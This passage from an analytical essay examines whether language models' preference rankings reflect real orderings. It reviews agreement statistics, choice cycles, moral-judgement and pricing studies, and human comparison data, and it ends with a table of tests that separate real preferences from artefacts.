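A division into good and bad options has a larger effect. If a model always ranks five pleasant options above five unpleasant ones but orders each group at random, 20 rankings have an expected W of 0.77. A researcher can detect this by calculating W within each group, where it should again be near 0.05.

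### Circles that never change

A model can also make stable choices that don't form an ordering. Suppose that under every wording it chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 80 per cent of the time and C over A 60 per cent of the time. By share of wins, A comes first with 65 per cent, then B with 45 and C with 40. This ranking is the same under every wording, so W is 1, even though it puts A above C and the model usually chooses C over A. Asking the model for a full list would hide this cycle, because a list has to put the options in order.

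Such circles matter when language models grade other models' answers. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that the resulting rankings depend on which model serves as the baseline. In the example above, A ranks above C when B is the baseline, because A beats B and C loses to B. When C is the baseline, B ranks above A.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for circles in models' moral judgements. Five models read two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and picked the worse one. Each sentence described a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical wellbeing. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, from severe to mild, and showed every pair within a set in both orders. Across the five models, this gave 60 sets of 21 choices. They read off the probability that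 the model assigned to each option instead of sampling answers.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices fitted a single ranking. Coin flips would produce a single ranking in about one set in 400, so the choices had a good deal of structure. But only 8 sets still fitted when every choice needed a probability of at least 90 per cent, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the circular choices that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. One of Grok's rankings nearly reversed, with a correlation of −0.86 between the rankings from the two orders. Repeating either prompt would have returned the same probabilities, so a researcher who used only one order would have found perfect agreement across repeats.

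When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over its 12 sets, four of the five models had full rankings, which were very similar to one another. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets, so Wasson and colleagues call it an artefact of averaging. An invented example shows how an average ranking could match none of the individual rankings, and why it might still be right.

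| Choice | First presentation order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| B over C | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| A over C | 30% | 80% | 55% |

The model's choices form a cycle in each presentation order, but averaging the two orders gives the ranking A, B, C. That ranking could be an accident of averaging two opposite cycles, or it could reflect a weak underlying ordering. A model that slightly prefers A to B and B to C would give exactly these figures if it also added 25 percentage points to whichever option came first, and the first presentation order showed A before B, B before C and C before A. These choices alone can't separate the two explanations. Repeating the comparisons with new descriptions and averaging again would help, since a real but weak ordering should reappear.

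Circles can also arise if a model switches between several orderings. A model that uses the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Researchers can test for switching because no mixture of orderings can bring those three shares to more than 200 per cent in total. Only 13 of the 60 sets in the moral study fitted a mixture of orderings, so switching doesn't explain most of those judgements.

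Chawla and colleagues found more support for switching in seven other models, which compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They first tested whether a single noisy ordering could explain each model's choices. If it could, a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. All the models broke this rule on every task, even with the wording and presentation order held constant.

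A single ordering can break the rule if some options are noisier than others, so Chawla and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single ordering, however noisy, can explain the choices. In the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used, if A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 4, A beats B 99 per cent of the time but beats C only 84 per cent of the time, even though C has the lowest mean. Cycles are stronger evidence against a single ordering. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

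### Agreement that any respondent would show

Nearly everyone would rank a free holiday above a parking fine and a parking fine above a broken leg. A model that gives this order under every wording has a W of 1, but we learn little about that model in particular.

High agreement doesn't require respondents with preferences. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, studied six methods of altering images to fool image classifiers and ranked them by how much of the change in a network's computation showed up in its output. The rankings from six networks agreed closely (W = 0.921). Armenta attributes the shared order to how far each method pushes an image past the boundary between two classes, which is mostly a property of the methods.

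Something similar may have happened with the moral judgements. In Wasson and colleagues' study, the average rankings put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. But people had also rated the descriptions of physical harm as more severe than those of disloyalty in all six sets. A model that responded only to severity would therefore put the same two principles first and last.

A researcher can estimate how much of an ordering is specific to one model by comparing the model's agreement with itself to its agreement with other models. If its rankings correlate at 0.90 with each other and at 0.88 with those of other models, hardly any of the ordering is specific to that model by this measure.

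Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, compared people's agreement with themselves over time to their agreement with one another. Participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each session and used it to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second of their two studies, predictions from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs on average, and predictions for two different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. The comparison between people had the advantage of more data, because its predictions drew on all of each person's sessions. Even so, much of each person's consistency seems to come from judgements that other people share.

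### A real ordering with low agreement

Agreement can be low even when a model has an underlying ordering. For example, a model might prefer each of the six tasks only slightly to the next, with neighbouring tasks' scores 0.2 apart. Each time it ranks them, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each score. The favourite would then beat the runner-up 56 per cent of the time and the last task 76 per cent of the time. Two such rankings would correlate at only 0.10 on average, and sixteen would have an expected W of 0.16, not far above the chance level of 0.06.

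Yet the average of a thousand of these rankings would almost always show the true order. W depends both on whether an order exists and on how far apart the options are. A researcher who gets a low W should therefore collect more repeats and check whether the average ranking stabilizes.

People's choices also become less stable when options are close. The second kidney study showed each of 52 participants the same six pairs of patients up to 20 times. On three pairs where almost everyone agreed, the average participant made the same choice more than 99 per cent of the time. On the three controversial pairs, this fell to between 86 and 88 per cent. These figures are the share of times a participant chose the patient they picked more often, so choosing at random 20 times would give about 59 per cent.

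Boerstler and colleagues found that choices on the controversial pairs were less stable when the two patients' fitted scores were closer together (a Spearman correlation of 0.54). People also took longer to answer when they departed from their usual choice. Both results fit a noisy ordering in which some options are close. However, the study estimated the scores from the same people's choices, so part of the correlation is a product of the method.

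### The Authority Stack study

Lee (2026) claims in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* that agreement confirms genuine preferences in eight models. The models chose between pairs of values, kinds of evidence and sources of information, giving 366,120 responses. Each prompt about values named two of ten values, such as security and self-direction, along with a professional field, a level of severity and a deadline. The model then made up a dilemma to match and chose A or B, repeating this five times for each combination.

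All five choices matched in 57.4 to 69.2 per cent of cases, depending on the model. At least three of the five matched in 100 per cent of cases for every model, and Lee bases the claim about genuine preferences on this second figure. But five choices between A and B can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so at least three always match, and random choices would also produce 100 per cent. The figure could be lower only if some answers were missing.

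The first figure is informative, because five coin flips all match only 6.25 per cent of the time. But very different kinds of model could produce it. A model that made its usual choice about 90 per cent of the time in every case would produce roughly the lower-end figure of 57.4 per cent. So would a model that always made the same choice in 55 per cent of cases and flipped a coin in the rest. The share of 3–2 splits would distinguish the two, since it would be about 9 per cent for the first model and 28 per cent for the second, but Lee doesn't report it.

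Lee attributes the disagreements to framing, but the model wrote a new story for each of the five versions instead of paraphrasing one. A model can choose security in a story about a bomb threat and self-direction in one about a private diary without being inconsistent. Lee acknowledges that the method may also inflate agreement, because a model can write stories that favour the value it tends to choose.

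Agreement varied between pairs of values. It was lowest for values that are close in meaning, such as security and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and almost perfect for hedonism against universalism. Security and universalism were also among every model's top three values, so a real ordering in which some values rank close together would produce this pattern. But the pairs with high agreement may be ones that any respondent would answer the same way.

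Lee also reports that 91.7 to 98.6 per cent of choices stayed the same when the models answered identical prompts again after three to four weeks. That gap can't be right for two of the models, because Lee gives their access dates as 9 and 10 April and says the full set of results runs only to 10 April.

These figures make models look more stable than the people in the kidney study, but the models had an easier test. They ran at temperature zero and saw the same text twice, while the people saw the patients switch sides and their details change order, often on different days. The measures also differ. A person who picks one patient 86 per cent of the time will give the same answer on two occasions only about 76 per cent of the time. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same rearranged questions.

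### Prices that don't fit one scale

A model's ranking of options can stay the same even when the amounts it assigns to them change. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Each prompt described what a user wanted, and the model estimated how much the user would be willing to pay. These estimates are judgements about the user's preferences rather than the models' own, but the test would work for either.

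Ford and colleagues asked for the same information in two ways. They asked the model for the most the user would pay for each of two flights, and they asked directly how much the second flight's price would have to change to make the two offers equally good. Suppose flight A costs $300 and flight B costs $350, and the model estimates that the user would pay at most $400 for A and $500 for B. The user would then gain $100 from A and $150 from B, so raising B's price by $50 would make the offers equally good. If both kinds of answer reflect one scale, the direct answer should also average $50.

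Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times. The questions were grouped into nine sets, one for each combination of three user descriptions and three kinds of product. For five models, no single assignment of values fitted the answers in any set. For Qwen 3.6 27B, no assignment fitted in four of the sets. Across the models, the typical error left by the best-fitting values was 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. Qwen had the largest errors on flights and hotels, so it wasn't necessarily more consistent than the other models. Its answers may have varied too much for the test to detect a contradiction.

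The two ways of asking gave significantly different amounts in 42 to 88 per cent of 48 comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six of the 48. They therefore agreed much more often on the direction of a preference than on its size, and a researcher who looked only at ranks would have missed most of the inconsistency. Ford and colleagues used one wording for each kind of question and didn't test people. They point out that people's stated prices also depend on framing, and that people's choices rarely violate transitivity by much once researchers allow for noise.

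Another way to test a scale is to add an option. Under the choice model in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the new option shouldn't change the relative odds of the others. If a model picks the poem twice as often as the bug when those are the only tasks, it should still do so when the spreadsheet is also available. Failing this test doesn't always count against an ordering, because a second poem would naturally take more choices from the first poem than from the bug.

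### Standing dispositions and constructed preferences

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported similar reversals in people who chose between two gambles and also put a price on each. One gamble offered a high chance of a small win and the other a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer gamble but set a higher price on the riskier one. The reversals mostly went in this direction, whereas noise would produce errors in both directions.

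Lichtenstein, Slovic and others came to argue that people often construct a preference when asked for it. The question affects what they attend to, so the chance of winning may matter more when they choose between bets, and the size of the prize may matter more when they put a price on one. The opposing view is that people have standing dispositions to value some things above others, and that each question measures these dispositions with its own error and bias.

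A high W for one kind of question is consistent with both views, because someone who constructs a preference the same way each time will also give the same ranking each time. The two views make different predictions when the kind of question changes. If there is a standing disposition, correcting for each question's known biases should bring the rankings together, whereas if people construct the preference, there may be no common ranking to recover.

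A language model's weights stay fixed between conversations, and it computes every answer afresh from them. The dispute is therefore about whether different questions draw on the same evaluation, rather than whether a preference is stored. Hung's results suggest that they do to some extent, but that the instrument contributes more to a model's ordering than the shared evaluation does. This fits a mixed view, in which models have some standing tendencies and much of the rest of the ordering depends on the question.

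One reply is that good predictions are enough, whatever produces the answers. Chawla and colleagues take this position in a footnote, saying only that models behave as if they chose from preference orderings and making no claim about the mechanism. This is reasonable for many uses. A company that wants to predict which hotel an assistant will book can rely on a constructed preference just as well as a standing one, provided the assistant always faces the same kind of question.

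But predictions based on agreement hold only for the conditions that produced it. If a model copies the order in which options are listed, its answers are perfectly predictable only until someone reorders the list. An average ranking can also be a poor guide to a single answer, and users usually see only one. In the table of presentation orders above, the average favours A over C, but the model picks C 70 per cent of the time under the first order. Predictable answers are also not enough to establish whether retiring a model would go against its interests, because a model could give the same answer about retirement every time out of a habit of phrasing, with no interest in the outcome.

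No single test distinguishes an underlying ordering from all of these alternatives. For each test, the table lists the explanation that a pass would rule out, or at least make much less likely.

| Test | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same prompt at temperature 1 | The ranking was a chance draw |
| Shuffle the list and correlate it with the ranking returned | The model copied the listing order |
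| Swap positions and answer letters in every pair | The model favoured a position or a letter |
| Leave out options that never move, and calculate W within groups of similar options | A few easy comparisons produced the agreement |
| Ask about every pair and count circles, both before and after averaging | The choices were stable but circular |
| Test whether a mixture of orderings predicts new choices better than one does | The average combined several different orderings |
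| Use paraphrases, plus a contrast question that should change the answer | The ranking depended on one phrase, or the model gave the same order whatever the question |
| Offer a neutral answer | The forced choice created the preference |
| Add another option to the menu | The preference held only for that pair |
| Ask for the same amount in two ways | The order was stable but the amounts behind it were not |
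| Change the instrument | The question format produced the ranking |
| Change the deployment context | The ranking belonged to one role |
| Compare the ranking with those of other models and of people | Any respondent would have given the same order |
| Collect more repeats when W is low | The options were close together, and noise hid a real order |
| Make the model carry out the option it picks | The ranking was only an answer to a question and did not extend to what the model does |
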